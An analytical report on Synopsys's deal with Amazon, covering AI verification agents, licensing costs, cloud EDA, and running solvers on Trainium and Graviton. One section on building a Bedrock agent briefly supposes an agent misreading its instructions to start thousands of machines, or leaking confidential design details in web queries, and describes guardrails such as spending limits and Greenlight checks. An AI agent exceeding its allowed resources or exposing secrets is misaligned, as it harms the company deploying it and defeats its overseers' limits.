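|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 times faster to validated RTL code | Synopsys's work with Nvidia | Synopsys's verification workflow without AgentEngineer |
| 20% more coverage | The same work | The same workflow |
| 25–40% less debugging time | Early evaluations of a workflow developed with Microsoft | Undisclosed |
| 10–30% higher productivity in writing RTL code | Fujitsu | What human experts would otherwise do |
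| Half as many tokens for a given task | An unnamed customer | The customer's own agents |

Synopsys developed the first workflow on Nvidia's agent software, using Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model (Synopsys, 2026). An agent reads the specification, the design and the existing tests, writes a test plan, and works until it reaches its coverage goal and has traced the failures. Synopsys said the process turned weeks of manual work into hours. That fits the claimed speedup of up to 50 times, since four 40-hour weeks divided by 50 is a little over three hours. But "up to" means 50 was the best result, and it is unclear how large or difficult the design was.

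Some of the gain could come from agents working without a break. An agent that worked at an engineer's pace for all 168 hours of a week would finish about four times as fast as an engineer who worked 40 hours. Agents can also run many simulations at once, if the customer has enough computers and software licenses. A fair comparison would count the cost of the computers and licenses as well as the time.

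The coverage claim is also ambiguous. If the old tests covered 70% of the listed situations, a 20% improvement could mean 84% or 90%, depending on whether Synopsys meant a relative increase or percentage points. Neither figure would be enough for a critical block. Even full coverage proves only that the tests reached every situation on the list, and a bug may depend on a situation that nobody listed.

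A day later, Synopsys (2026) published much smaller gains from the workflow with Microsoft, which also finds failures and their causes. A 40% cut in debugging time makes debugging about 1.7 times faster, but if debugging takes half of verification time, verification as a whole becomes only 1.25 times faster. The two workflows cover different amounts of work, so the results don't contradict each other. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what Amazon could expect at first, because it comes from several evaluations and Synopsys gave a range. AMD was using the workflows but had not finished evaluating them.

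Synopsys said a second workflow with Microsoft, for physical design, improved results, but didn't say by how much. It also claimed a threefold productivity gain for analog design, which would be useful for the physical layers of interface blocks. But according to a footnote, that gain came from the layout software underneath the agents.

Fujitsu is the only named customer to give a productivity figure. Toshio Yoshida, who leads its advanced computing development, attributed the figure to tasks such as reorganizing existing code and writing assertions, which are statements the simulator checks as it runs. AheadComputing, a processor startup, reported less manual work in physical design but gave no number. Intel said its work with the verification agent showed "the promise of agentic AI for debug".

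Nvidia has had a more dramatic result on a narrow task. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said AI had moved a library of small circuits to a new manufacturing process in one night, a job that used to take eight engineers ten months. The library contains many similar circuits, and software can check each one automatically. Dally also said that Nvidia was still a long way from having AI design a whole GPU.

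There is less evidence from public tests, and it becomes outdated quickly. In June 2025, Nvidia researchers published CVDP, a set of 783 problems in hardware design and verification. The best model they tried solved no more than 34% of the code-writing problems at the first attempt. Agents did especially poorly at verifying designs and reusing existing code, which Amazon's engineers do a lot because each new Trainium chip builds on earlier ones. However, AI models have become far better at programming since then, so the scores are a poor guide to how the agents Amazon would use will perform.

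### The effect on a chip's schedule

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and four months to manufacture, and verification accounts for half of the design time. These are assumed figures, not Amazon's. If the stages follow one another, the total time is:

9 months of other design work + (9 months of verification ÷ speedup) + 4 months of manufacturing

| Verification speedup | Time for verification | Total time |
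|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 22 months |
| 1.25 times | 7.2 months | 20.2 months |
| 2 times | 4.5 months | 17.5 months |
| 10 times | 0.9 months | 13.9 months |
| 50 times | 0.2 months | 13.2 months |

If verification were 50 times faster, the chip would be ready in about 13 months instead of 22, an overall speedup of 1.7 times. Going from 10 times to 50 times faster accounts for only three weeks of that saving, so beyond 10 times Amazon would gain more from speeding up the other design work.

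The actual time saved would be smaller because the stages overlap. Engineers usually start on the layout while others are still testing the code. If four of the nine months of verification overlapped with other work, that work would still take four months, on top of the 13 months when no verification is under way. Making verification 50 times faster would then cut the total to about 17 months.

Better coverage could save as much time as faster work. In this example, a bug that forces a second tape-out adds at least four months of manufacturing, plus the time to find and fix it. Agents that caught one such bug would save that time even if they didn't shorten the first design. However, Amazon can't assume that 20% more coverage means 20% fewer serious bugs, because the remaining bugs may occur in the rarest situations.

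Amazon could also use the time saved to improve its chips instead of releasing them earlier. If an agent can test a change overnight, engineers can compare many versions of a circuit before choosing one. In the Amazon announcement, Peter DeSantis said that Synopsys helps Amazon move faster and deliver "more capable, efficient computing".

Trainium4 will probably benefit less than the chips after it. Amazon expects to have it in data centers in the second half of 2027. If manufacturing takes four months, and testing and installation take some time after that, the design should be nearly finished by the time Synopsys's agents become generally available. Amazon may have early access to the agents, but neither company has said so.

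### Could AI replace commercial design software?

If AI can do so much of an engineer's work, it might eventually do the work of the design software too. Investors took this possibility more seriously after OpenAI introduced Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip, in June 2026. OpenAI said its own AI models had helped take the chip from design to production in nine months. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives the usual time from concept to tape-out as two to three years.

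The two periods may not start at the same point, since a concept comes before detailed design work. Broadcom, which has long experience and many ready-made blocks, also handled the physical implementation and networking. OpenAI's models may have saved a lot of time, but their contribution can't be separated from Broadcom's. Broadcom would normally use commercial design software for its share of the work, so Jalapeño is better evidence that AI can speed up engineers than that it can replace their tools.

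On Synopsys's August earnings call, Needham analyst Charles Shi asked whether an AI model could design a chip from start to finish without commercial software. A developer might train such a model on data from the tools it would replace. According to StatementDog, Ghazi replied that customers won't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip unless they are confident it will work. He argued that models need software that gives accurate, repeatable answers based on physics, and that agents run that software more often as they do more engineering.

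Ghazi's argument is strongest for signoff. If an AI model predicted whether each of a chip's 100 million signal paths was fast enough, and was right 99.999% of the time, it would still misjudge 1,000 paths. One missed fault could make the chip unusable at its intended speed. An agent could use the model's quick estimates to choose between layouts, but Amazon would want a trusted program to check the final one. The factory also has to accept the results, and it works with established software suppliers to match their calculations to its processes.

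Some of Synopsys's software would be easier to replace than the rest. A simulator is a complicated but ordinary program, and engineers can already use free ones for some tasks. AI agents could help write better ones and compare their results with those of commercial products. Amazon might then keep Synopsys's software for the final checks but do more of its everyday testing with other simulators. Signoff software would be harder to replace because an error there may stay hidden until the chip comes back from the factory.

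AI could also make it easier for Amazon to switch between commercial suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence. Engineers spend years learning one company's tools and writing scripts for them. An agent might be able to learn another company's commands and translate those scripts. Synopsys's software would still be necessary in some form, but the company might have to charge less for it.

OpenAI's next step supports Ghazi's view, at least for now. On September 30, OpenAI and Synopsys announced plans to develop GPT-Synopsys, a version of OpenAI's technology that specializes in chip design. Existing agents mostly connect general-purpose models to design tools. The companies want GPT-Synopsys to learn to run the tools as an expert would, interpret the output and keep improving a design. OpenAI will license Synopsys's software to develop GPT-Synopsys, and the two companies will share the revenue.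 OpenAI would have less reason to make this deal if it had a practical way to do without such software.

The partnership has risks for Synopsys as well. OpenAI will learn a lot about how experts use the tools, and the companies haven't said whether it could apply that knowledge to competing software. Customers may also begin to see OpenAI as the main supplier and Synopsys as one part of the service. The companies had announced neither a release date nor a pricing structure, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*.

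GPT-Synopsys may not suit Amazon's most secret work because it will run on computers that OpenAI manages. The companies promise to encrypt customers' designs and not to train the model on them. But OpenAI now develops AI chips of its own, so Amazon may prefer Autopilot, which it could run on its own cloud with a model of its choice.

### Paying for what the agents use

Companies usually license design software for several years at a time, with a limit on how many copies of a program can run at once. An engineer might run a few simulations and study the results before running more, while an agent can request hundreds without pausing. If Amazon kept the same number of licenses, many of the agents' jobs would wait for a free one, and much of the possible speedup would be lost.

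Synopsys therefore wants to charge for usage as well as subscriptions. Ghazi said in August that customers could subscribe to an agent or a complete workflow, then pay more as it used more of the underlying software. He said that early customers' agents ran the tools "at a significantly higher rate" but didn't give a number. Usage charges would apply even if Amazon built its own agents, since those agents would still need Synopsys's software.

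As an example with invented figures, suppose Amazon pays $10 million a year for a million hours of software use, and $5 for each additional hour.

| Hours used in a year | Subscription | Extra use | Total | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | $10 million | None | $10 million | $12.50 |
| 2 million | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million | $7.50 |
| 5 million | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million | $6.00 |

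If agents raised use from 800,000 to 2 million hours, Amazon would pay 50% more in total but 40% less per hour. The extra runs would be a waste of money if agents only repeated failed attempts, but finding a serious bug could easily justify $5 million.

Synopsys also has mixed incentives when it sells both the agents and the software they run. A better agent might need half as many simulations to find a bug, which would reduce Synopsys's income from usage fees. Amazon could protect itself with a spending cap, or by paying for finished tasks instead of hours. Custom agents would also give Amazon more control over how often the tools run.

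Synopsys would receive usage payments while engineers were still designing a chip, much sooner than it would receive royalties on the adapted blocks. It would earn the usage payments even if Amazon later canceled the chip.

At its Investor Day, Synopsys said it would charge for its tools, agents and Autopilot through both subscriptions and usage fees. It also set a target of growing its design software and test hardware business by at least 13% a year from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030, which would make that business about 63% larger. The business grew 8.5% in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, partly because of record hardware sales. Synopsys hasn't said how much of the targeted growth it expects to come from agents, or whether Amazon has agreed to pay by use.

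Competition will limit what Synopsys can charge. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reported that all three companies showed new agents in July, all built on Nvidia's agent software. Cadence introduced AuraStack, an agent that completes its range from chips to whole systems, while Siemens added agents that check their own work. Like Synopsys, Cadence claims Level 5 autonomy, but on its own scale. It planned to give customers early access to that level in the second half of 2026, so neither company seems to have a long lead.

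The companies' speedup figures are a poor basis for choosing between them, because each company picks its own tasks and baselines. Amazon could compare the agents better by testing them on bugs from a finished chip such as Graviton4. Its engineers already know the correct fixes, so they could give each agent the faulty code and measure how many bugs it fixed, how many wrong fixes it proposed and how much software it used.

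## What Synopsys gets from Amazon's cloud and processors

Synopsys gets rented computers and AI models for its own engineers, and help running its physics simulation software on Amazon's chips. The cloud services should be useful straight away, because Synopsys has to run huge numbers of tests on its software and chip blocks. The work on Amazon's chips is harder to value. Graviton can run physics simulations much as other server processors do, but Trainium, which Amazon built for AI, lacks a number format that many of these simulations need.

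### Design jobs on EC2

Suppose Synopsys engineers have drawn a new PHY and want to know whether it will work in all conditions. They simulate it with five variations of the manufacturing process, at three voltages and four temperatures, which makes 60 combinations. Transistors also differ slightly at random, so the engineers repeat each combination 50 times with different random values. None of these 3,000 simulations depends on the result of another.

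Running 3,000 one-hour simulations on 300 machines takes ten hours. On EC2, Synopsys could rent 3,000 machines and finish in one hour. At 50 cents per machine per hour, it would pay $1,500 to rent either 300 machines for ten hours or 3,000 for one. Short jobs also suit EC2's Spot machines, which are spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount and can take back at two minutes' notice. If AWS took one back, Synopsys would lose at most an hour's work.

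Synopsys owns the simulator, so it can run 3,000 simulations at once without the software licenses a customer would need. It can test new versions of its EDA programs the same way, by running them on thousands of old designs and comparing the results with those from the previous versions.

Slow storage can cancel out the benefit. If each of the 3,000 machines reads 20 gigabytes from shared storage that delivers 10 gigabytes a second in total, the reading takes 100 minutes, longer than the simulations. Engineers can copy common files to disks inside the machines or spread them over many storage servers. Synopsys said it was adopting Amazon's cloud storage but didn't say which services.

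Other jobs are much harder to split. Physical verification, which checks a layout against the factory's rules, may have to keep a large part of the design in memory for many hours. If one hour of a four-hour job has to run step by step, extra machines cannot bring the total below an hour, but a faster processor can. AWS's *Announcing new memory-optimized Amazon EC2 X8aedz Instances* (2025) recommends machines for this work that have AMD processors running at up to 5 gigahertz, a large memory and fast local disks.

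Amazon now wants its own processors to handle chip design work too. In December 2026 it introduced six types of EC2 machine with Graviton5, its latest Graviton processor. According to Hardwareluxx, one of them, the X9gdz, runs at a higher clock speed for chip design and simulation, and is available as a preview. The related X9g has up to 3 terabytes of memory.

Renting computers usually costs more than owning them if they are busy all the time, so Synopsys will probably keep some of its own and use EC2 when demand is high, such as before a software release or a tape-out. In a statement that AWS published, Arm gave a similar reason for running EDA in the cloud, saying it can match its computing power to the complexity of a design.

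### One agent on Bedrock

Synopsys will use Bedrock to build agents for its own developers, separate from the ones it sells to Amazon. For example, if overnight tests show that a new version of its circuit simulator is 8% slower on one design, an engineer could ask an agent to find which of the 40 code changes since the last good version caused the slowdown.

The engineer, or whoever built the agent, first has to choose a model. Bedrock offers Anthropic's Claude models, and in June 2026 AWS added Google's Gemma 4. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports that customers can now also use Amazon's Ergo, an inexpensive model for programming and other multi-step tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna are available to eligible customers through the Daybreak security program. Ergo might be good enough to run the tests, with a more expensive model used to understand the code.

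The model can't run the simulator itself, so it writes a tool call, a short request that names a program and the settings to use. AgentCore, a group of Bedrock services for running agents, includes a gateway that connects agents to such programs. Here the first call is for a test of the version after change 20. A scheduling program starts an EC2 machine, runs the test, shuts the machine down and returns the running time.

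If that version was still fast, the fault must be in one of the last 20 changes, so the agent tries change 30 next. It needs at most six tests to find the faulty change. At two hours each, six tests take 12 hours on one machine. The agent could test all 40 versions at once and finish in two hours, but that would use 80 machine-hours instead of at most 12. After finding the faulty change, the agent reads it, proposes a repair, repeats the tests and sends the result to the engineer.

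An agent like this needs limits, because it can start machines and read valuable source code. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026), a new service called IAM for Agents gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials. Synopsys could let this agent read the simulator's code but not a customer's design. The new Bedrock Gateway also lets administrators set spending limits and choose which teams can run which models.

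Amazon's Greenlight goes further, but is still in preview. A company writes a rule in ordinary language, such as a limit on how many machines an agent may start, and Greenlight turns it into a check that runs outside the model. 聯合新聞網's *AWS re:Invent 登場 Trainium4與3SR雙晶片+代理式資安受矚目* (2026) reports that Greenlight blocks a forbidden action before the agent can take it and looks for rules that conflict. With such a limit in place, an agent that misread its instructions would be unable to start 3,000 machines.

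AgentCore also handles memory, identity, policies and evaluations, according to Analytics India Magazine. In 2026 AWS added web search for agents and a managed knowledge base, which finds relevant passages in a company's documents. Synopsys has many years of manuals and bug reports that would suit a knowledge base. It might be warier of web search, since an agent could reveal confidential details in its queries.

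Synopsys hasn't said which of these models and services it will use. It also has options outside Bedrock, because it already builds agents with Nvidia's models and is developing GPT-Synopsys with OpenAI.

### Heat in a stacked chip

Multiphysics simulation is necessary when one physical effect changes another. In a stacked chip, for example, a processor die may sit under a second die, so its heat has to pass through the upper die to reach the cooler. The hotter the lower die gets, the more current leaks through its transistors when they should be off, which produces more heat.

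Engineers begin with a power map, which shows how much power each part of the die uses. A program called a solver divides the chip into millions of small cells and writes an equation for each one. Once temperatures are steady, all the heat a cell produces has to flow out to its neighbors:

Power in the cell = sum over its neighbors of (cell temperature − neighbor temperature) ÷ thermal resistance between them

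The solver finds the temperatures that satisfy all the equations together. It then recalculates the leakage at those temperatures, updates the power map and starts again.

The table shows the process with invented figures and treats the whole die as a single cell. The coolant is at 40°C, and each watt warms the die by 0.4°C. The transistors use 80 watts for useful work and leak 10 watts at 60°C. The leakage doubles with every further 25°C.

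| Pass | Assumed temperature | Leakage | Total power | New temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60°C | 10.0 W | 90.0 W | 76.0°C |
| 2 | 76.0°C | 15.6 W | 95.6 W | 78.2°C |
| 3 | 78.2°C | 16.6 W | 96.6 W | 78.6°C |
| 4 | 78.6°C | 16.8 W | 96.8 W | 78.7°C |

The temperature settles at almost 79°C, well above the first guess. If the upper die conducted heat less well, so that each watt warmed the lower one by 0.8°C, the temperature would never settle. Each pass would add more leakage than the last, and a real chip would have to slow down or switch off to avoid damage.

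Heat also affects timing. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so wires at 79°C have roughly 7% more resistance than at 60°C. If a signal path needs 490 of the 500 picoseconds available at 2 gigahertz when the chip is at 60°C, and wire resistance accounts for 240 of them, the path would need about 507 picoseconds at 79°C, and the chip would fail at its intended speed. Engineers might shorten the wire or use stronger transistors, but either changes the power map, so they have to run the loop again.

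### Ansys and Multiphysics Fusion

Synopsys bought Ansys, the leading maker of such software, in July 2025 for about $35 billion (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Before that, chip designers typically checked timing in a Synopsys program and heat or voltage in an Ansys one, and carried the results between them. Synopsys is now joining the two product lines by putting Ansys technology into some Synopsys programs and Synopsys technology into some Ansys programs, according to Ghazi (quoted in Wong, 2026).

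Synopsys (2026) released the first joint products for chip designers in June under the name Multiphysics Fusion.

| Product | What it adds to the design software | Claimed speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Timing signoff | Heat, mechanical stress and voltage loss | Up to 3 times |
| Design closure, the last round of fixes | Voltage loss | Up to 10 times |
| Multi-die design | Heat, power supply and electromagnetic effects, calculated together | None given |
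| Analog and photonic design | Electromagnetic effects and the behavior of light | Up to 10 times for one program on Nvidia GPUs |

The voltage loss in the table, which engineers call IR drop, happens in the wires that supply power. A transistor that gets too little voltage switches slowly, so a path can fail even if the signal wires are short.

Futurum Group's *Will the First Wave of Synopsys Multiphysics Fusion Start the Next Wave* notes that every headline figure is an "up to" figure and several come from pilot designs. Among customers, MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, reported a running time ten times shorter, while Nvidia reported a gain of up to five times in design closure in selected pilot designs. Some of the gain comes from running calculations on GPUs and some from joining the programs, and the published figures don't separate the two.

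Better chips may matter more than faster calculation. An engineer who can't calculate the temperature of each part of the die has to assume the whole die could be very hot, perhaps 100°C, and leave extra time on every signal path. Futurum Group argues that recovering even part of this margin would save space and power on chips that sell for thousands of dollars each.

### Moving solvers to Graviton

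Graviton is the easier of Amazon's two processors to support. It handles the same number formats as Intel and AMD processors but uses Arm instructions instead of x86. Synopsys has to recompile its code, replace any parts written for specific x86 instructions, and make sure every outside library has an Arm version.

Synopsys then has to repeat its tests. A program can give slightly different answers on two processors, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. In most software nobody would notice, but in signoff a change in the last digits could turn a pass into a failure. Customers will not trust the new version with a chip worth hundreds of millions of dollars until Synopsys shows them that the differences are harmless.

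When AWS began to run Synopsys's VCS simulator on Graviton2 in December 2020, it used the Fine-Grained Parallelism version, which divides a single simulation between many processor cores. Synopsys reported that this improved simulation performance, which helped AWS develop chips sooner. Graviton5 has 192 cores, compared with Graviton2's 64, and Amazon (2025) lists EDA among the jobs that should benefit from its faster exchange of data between cores. A simulator can't necessarily make good use of three times as many cores, because the cores spend more time waiting for each other's results.

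Amazon also used Graviton for some of the design work on Trainium4. According to 聯合新聞網, AI agents running on Trainium worked with design tools on Graviton and finished in about a week what would have taken engineers months. Amazon hasn't said whose tools it used.

### Moving solvers to Trainium

Trainium is a poor match for a conventional solver, mainly because of its number formats. Solvers usually work in FP64, a 64-bit format that keeps about 16 significant digits. AWS's *Data Types*, part of the documentation for Trainium programmers, lists FP32 as the widest format for numbers with a fractional part in all three generations of the chip. FP32 keeps about seven digits. Trainium2 and Trainium3 can handle 64-bit whole numbers, but they convert them to FP32 for matrix multiplication.

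The speeds below come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*, in trillions of calculations a second for each chip.

| Format | Significant digits | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | About 16 | Not listed | Not listed |
| FP32 | About 7 | 181 | 183 |
| BF16 | 2 to 3 | 667 | 671 |
| FP8 | About 1 | 1,299 | 2,517 |

Amazon nearly doubled FP8 speed between the two generations but improved FP32 speed by only 1%. AI models can work with imprecise numbers because they combine so many of them, so Amazon has devoted its transistors to the formats that most customers use. Amazon would need a new circuit to add FP64, and nothing in the agreement suggests that it plans one.

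Seven digits may be too few for calculating a temperature, because solving millions of linked equations can magnify rounding errors. Mathematicians measure this magnification with a condition number, and the worst relative error is roughly that number times the rounding error. In FP32 the rounding error is about 6 in 100 million. With a condition number of a million, the result could be wrong by 6%, or more than two degrees in the 39-degree rise of the earlier example. In FP64 the error would be far too small to matter.

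Mixed precision is one way around the problem. The solver finds a rough answer in FP32, then uses FP64 to check how far each equation is from balancing. It solves for a correction in FP32, adds it to the answer and checks again. If each round leaves 6% of the previous error, three rounds reduce the error to about 0.02% of its original size. On Amazon's hardware, a Graviton processor could do the FP64 checks while Trainium did the rest. The two would have to exchange data in every round, which could use up much of the time saved. The method also fails if the equations magnify errors so much that the first FP32 answer is useless.

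Programmers could instead represent each number as a pair of FP32 values, which together keep about 14 digits. But each multiplication would then take many operations, so Trainium would lose much of its speed.

Memory speed is an obstacle as well as precision. In the heat calculation, each cell has at most six neighbors, so ten million cells require storing only about 70 million of the 100 trillion numbers in a full table of every cell against every other. Trainium3 can read those 70 million from memory in a little over a tenth of a millisecond, assuming four bytes for each value and four for its position. At that rate, one pass would run at just over 1 trillion calculations a second, less than 1% of the chip's top speed in FP32. The matrix circuits that make Trainium good at AI would be mostly idle.

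Synopsys would also have to rewrite a lot of code. Its GPU versions use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and libraries such as cuDSS, which solves large sets of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. Nvidia says cuDSS runs up to 13 times faster on a GPU. Trainium programmers use Amazon's Neuron software, and can control the chip more directly with a language called the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *NKI API Common Fields*, NKI's arithmetic instructions convert their inputs to FP32 before calculating, so using NKI wouldn't remove the limit on precision. Programmers also have to plan how data moves within the chip, because Trainium3 doesn't automatically synchronize its cores' fast memories (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*).

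AI surrogate models would suit Trainium much better, because they use the kind of arithmetic it is built for. A surrogate is a neural network trained on a solver's results to predict the answer for a new design. Suppose an engineer wants to compare 10,000 arrangements of a stacked chip. Synopsys's solver calculates the temperatures for 2,000 of them, and the network, once trained on those results, estimates the rest in seconds. The solver then checks the best 20, so it runs 2,020 times instead of 10,000.

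A surrogate can fail badly on a design unlike those it was trained on, such as a stack of three dies when it was trained only on stacks of two, so engineers would still want a conventional solver for signoff. Synopsys and Amazon haven't said which of these approaches they will take. "Accelerate multiphysics solutions on Trainium and Graviton" could mean running conventional solvers on Graviton and surrogates on Trainium, which would be the most natural division of the work.

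### Nvidia and Microsoft

Nvidia has a long head start on Amazon in this area. On December 1, 2025, Synopsys (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Nvidia to speed up a broad range of Synopsys software on Nvidia's GPUs, build AI agents, and market the results together. Nvidia also bought $2 billion of Synopsys shares at $414.79 each. By July 2026, Synopsys had more than 20 EDA and multiphysics products that could use GPUs. They include Icepak, an Ansys program that simulates electronics cooling, which an AI agent can now set up and run by itself.

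Nvidia invested cash in Synopsys and wants engineers to buy its GPUs, whereas Amazon bought no shares but is paying for IP and software that it will use itself. Nvidia's announcement also names the libraries and types of calculation involved in simulation, while Amazon's release has one sentence on the subject.

Trainium would have to compete with Nvidia's GPUs. Honda simulated airflow 34 times faster on four Nvidia GB200 processors than on 1,920 rented CPU cores, and cut the cost by a factor of 38, according to Synopsys (2026). These figures imply that the four GPUs cost about 10% less per hour than the CPU cores.

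Astera Labs, which makes connection chips for AI systems, had a smaller gain with PrimeSim, Synopsys's circuit simulator. PrimeSim ran 3.5 times faster on EC2 machines with Nvidia's B200 GPUs than on those without them. In July, Synopsys claimed a speedup of up to 18 times, so the result depends heavily on the circuit and the comparison. Astera would save money only if the GPU machines cost less than 3.5 times as much per hour as the others.

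AWS already rents out machines that use Nvidia chips to accelerate Synopsys software. If the software ran well on Amazon's Trainium chips, Amazon could keep the profit that now goes to Nvidia. Synopsys would gain a second type of accelerator and depend less on Nvidia.

Synopsys's relationship with Microsoft overlaps more with the cloud part of the Amazon deal. In 2022 Synopsys launched Synopsys Cloud, which rents design software to customers together with the Azure computers to run it on. The two companies have also worked together on Copilot and agent workflows. Synopsys hasn't said AWS will replace Azure in any of this. It describes the Nvidia partnership as "not exclusive", and the Amazon release contains no promise of exclusivity either, so Synopsys will most likely use several clouds.

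### Can Synopsys stay neutral?

Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI all design AI chips, and all of them work with Synopsys. They need to trust Synopsys not to pass on their secrets or favor one of them.

Nvidia's investment raised the question most directly. Its $2 billion bought about 4.8 million shares, or 2.5% of the company. That is too little to control Synopsys, and the announcement does not mention a board seat. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, does not seem to have been put off. Synopsys (2026) reported in July that AMD had designed the MI455X GPU using Synopsys's multi-die, multiphysics and AI products, among others. But AMD probably began that chip before Nvidia bought the shares, and changing software partway through would have been expensive, so its next designs will be a better test of whether the investment deterred it.

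Favoritism could be harder to detect than a leak. Synopsys has to decide whose chips its programmers support first and whose requests they answer first. For now, its fastest simulation software works on Nvidia's GPUs. The project with Amazon should make Synopsys more neutral if it gets effort and staff comparable to the Nvidia work.

Most large customers run Synopsys's design software on computers they control, so Synopsys never sees the complete design. It learns more when a customer sends it a faulty circuit to investigate, and more still when it adapts a block to a customer's chip. An engineer who has worked on a link for Trainium would still remember that work when starting on a link for Microsoft. Suppliers usually protect customers' information through confidentiality agreements, separate teams and records of who opened which files. The contract also has to settle which improvements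 Synopsys can reuse. Synopsys hasn't published the terms for its application-optimized customers.

Synopsys's move to EC2 also means that if it develops a block for Microsoft or AMD on AWS, a competitor of that customer will own the computers that hold the files. Amazon has tried to address this concern with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS's *Amazon EC2 C9g and C9gd instances are now available in Asia Pacific* (2026) describes as separating customers from each other and from AWS's own staff. Amazon uses formal verification to prove that the separation works.

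The proof is valuable, but it doesn't protect against stolen passwords or storage folders that Synopsys has opened to the wrong people. AWS would also still know how much computing Synopsys used and when, which might hint at a coming tape-out if Synopsys kept each project in a separate account. The most cautious customers may ask Synopsys to keep their projects off AWS.

### Are the companies buying each other's sales?

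Tom's Hardware saw some mutual back-scratching in the agreement. A harsher version of this criticism is that each company buys things it doesn't need so that the other can report more sales. In the extreme case, Amazon could pay Synopsys $100 million for software and Synopsys could pay the same amount back for cloud services. Both would report higher revenue, but neither would be better off.

Amazon made similar deals with Marvell in December 2024 and Qualcomm in September 2026, and both companies agreed to use AWS for chip design. Three such deals in less than two years suggest that Amazon routinely asks its chip suppliers to become cloud customers.

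Amazon has ordinary commercial reasons to ask Synopsys to use its cloud. Amazon has the most bargaining power just before it signs a large order, and cloud customers tend to stay because moving their files and software is expensive. Chip companies are also good reference customers. If Synopsys develops its own programs on EC2, other engineering firms will be more willing to run those programs there.

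Amazon's cloud also suits suppliers such as Synopsys and Marvell, which need a great deal of computing at some times and much less at others. Synopsys can also test its programs on the machines that Amazon's engineers use and find faults before they do. If Synopsys would have rented computers anyway, choosing Amazon costs it little and may help it win the larger contract.

The Marvell case is weak evidence that these deals don't simply commit each company to keep buying from the other. Marvell reportedly lost Trainium3 to Alchip, though Amazon may have made that choice before it signed the agreement with Marvell.

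Accounting rules also limit the revenue Synopsys can report. Under US rules, a company that pays its own customer generally has to subtract the payment from its revenue, unless it gets something separate in return at a fair price. If Synopsys paid $60 million for cloud services worth $50 million, it would have to deduct the other $10 million from its revenue from Amazon. Auditors can start with AWS's published prices to judge what the services are worth, although large customers negotiate discounts.

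Even at a fair price, Synopsys may be buying services it doesn't need. Suppose Amazon pays Synopsys $200 million a year and Synopsys spends $50 million a year on AWS. If Synopsys would otherwise have spent $40 million on its own computers or on Azure, only $10 million is extra, and the criticism is weak. If it would have spent nothing, a quarter of Amazon's payment is going back to Amazon for services that Synopsys didn't want. Judging the criticism therefore requires an estimate of what Synopsys would have bought without the agreement, as well as the size of the cloud contract.

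The companies have not published the four figures that would be enough to judge the arrangement: how much Synopsys has committed to spend on AWS, how much it spent on computing before, how its discount compares with those of similar customers, and how much of Amazon's $1 billion depends on that spending. Synopsys's next annual report may give a total for its purchase commitments. A sharp rise in that total would be a clue to the size of its AWS commitment, even if the report doesn't name Amazon.
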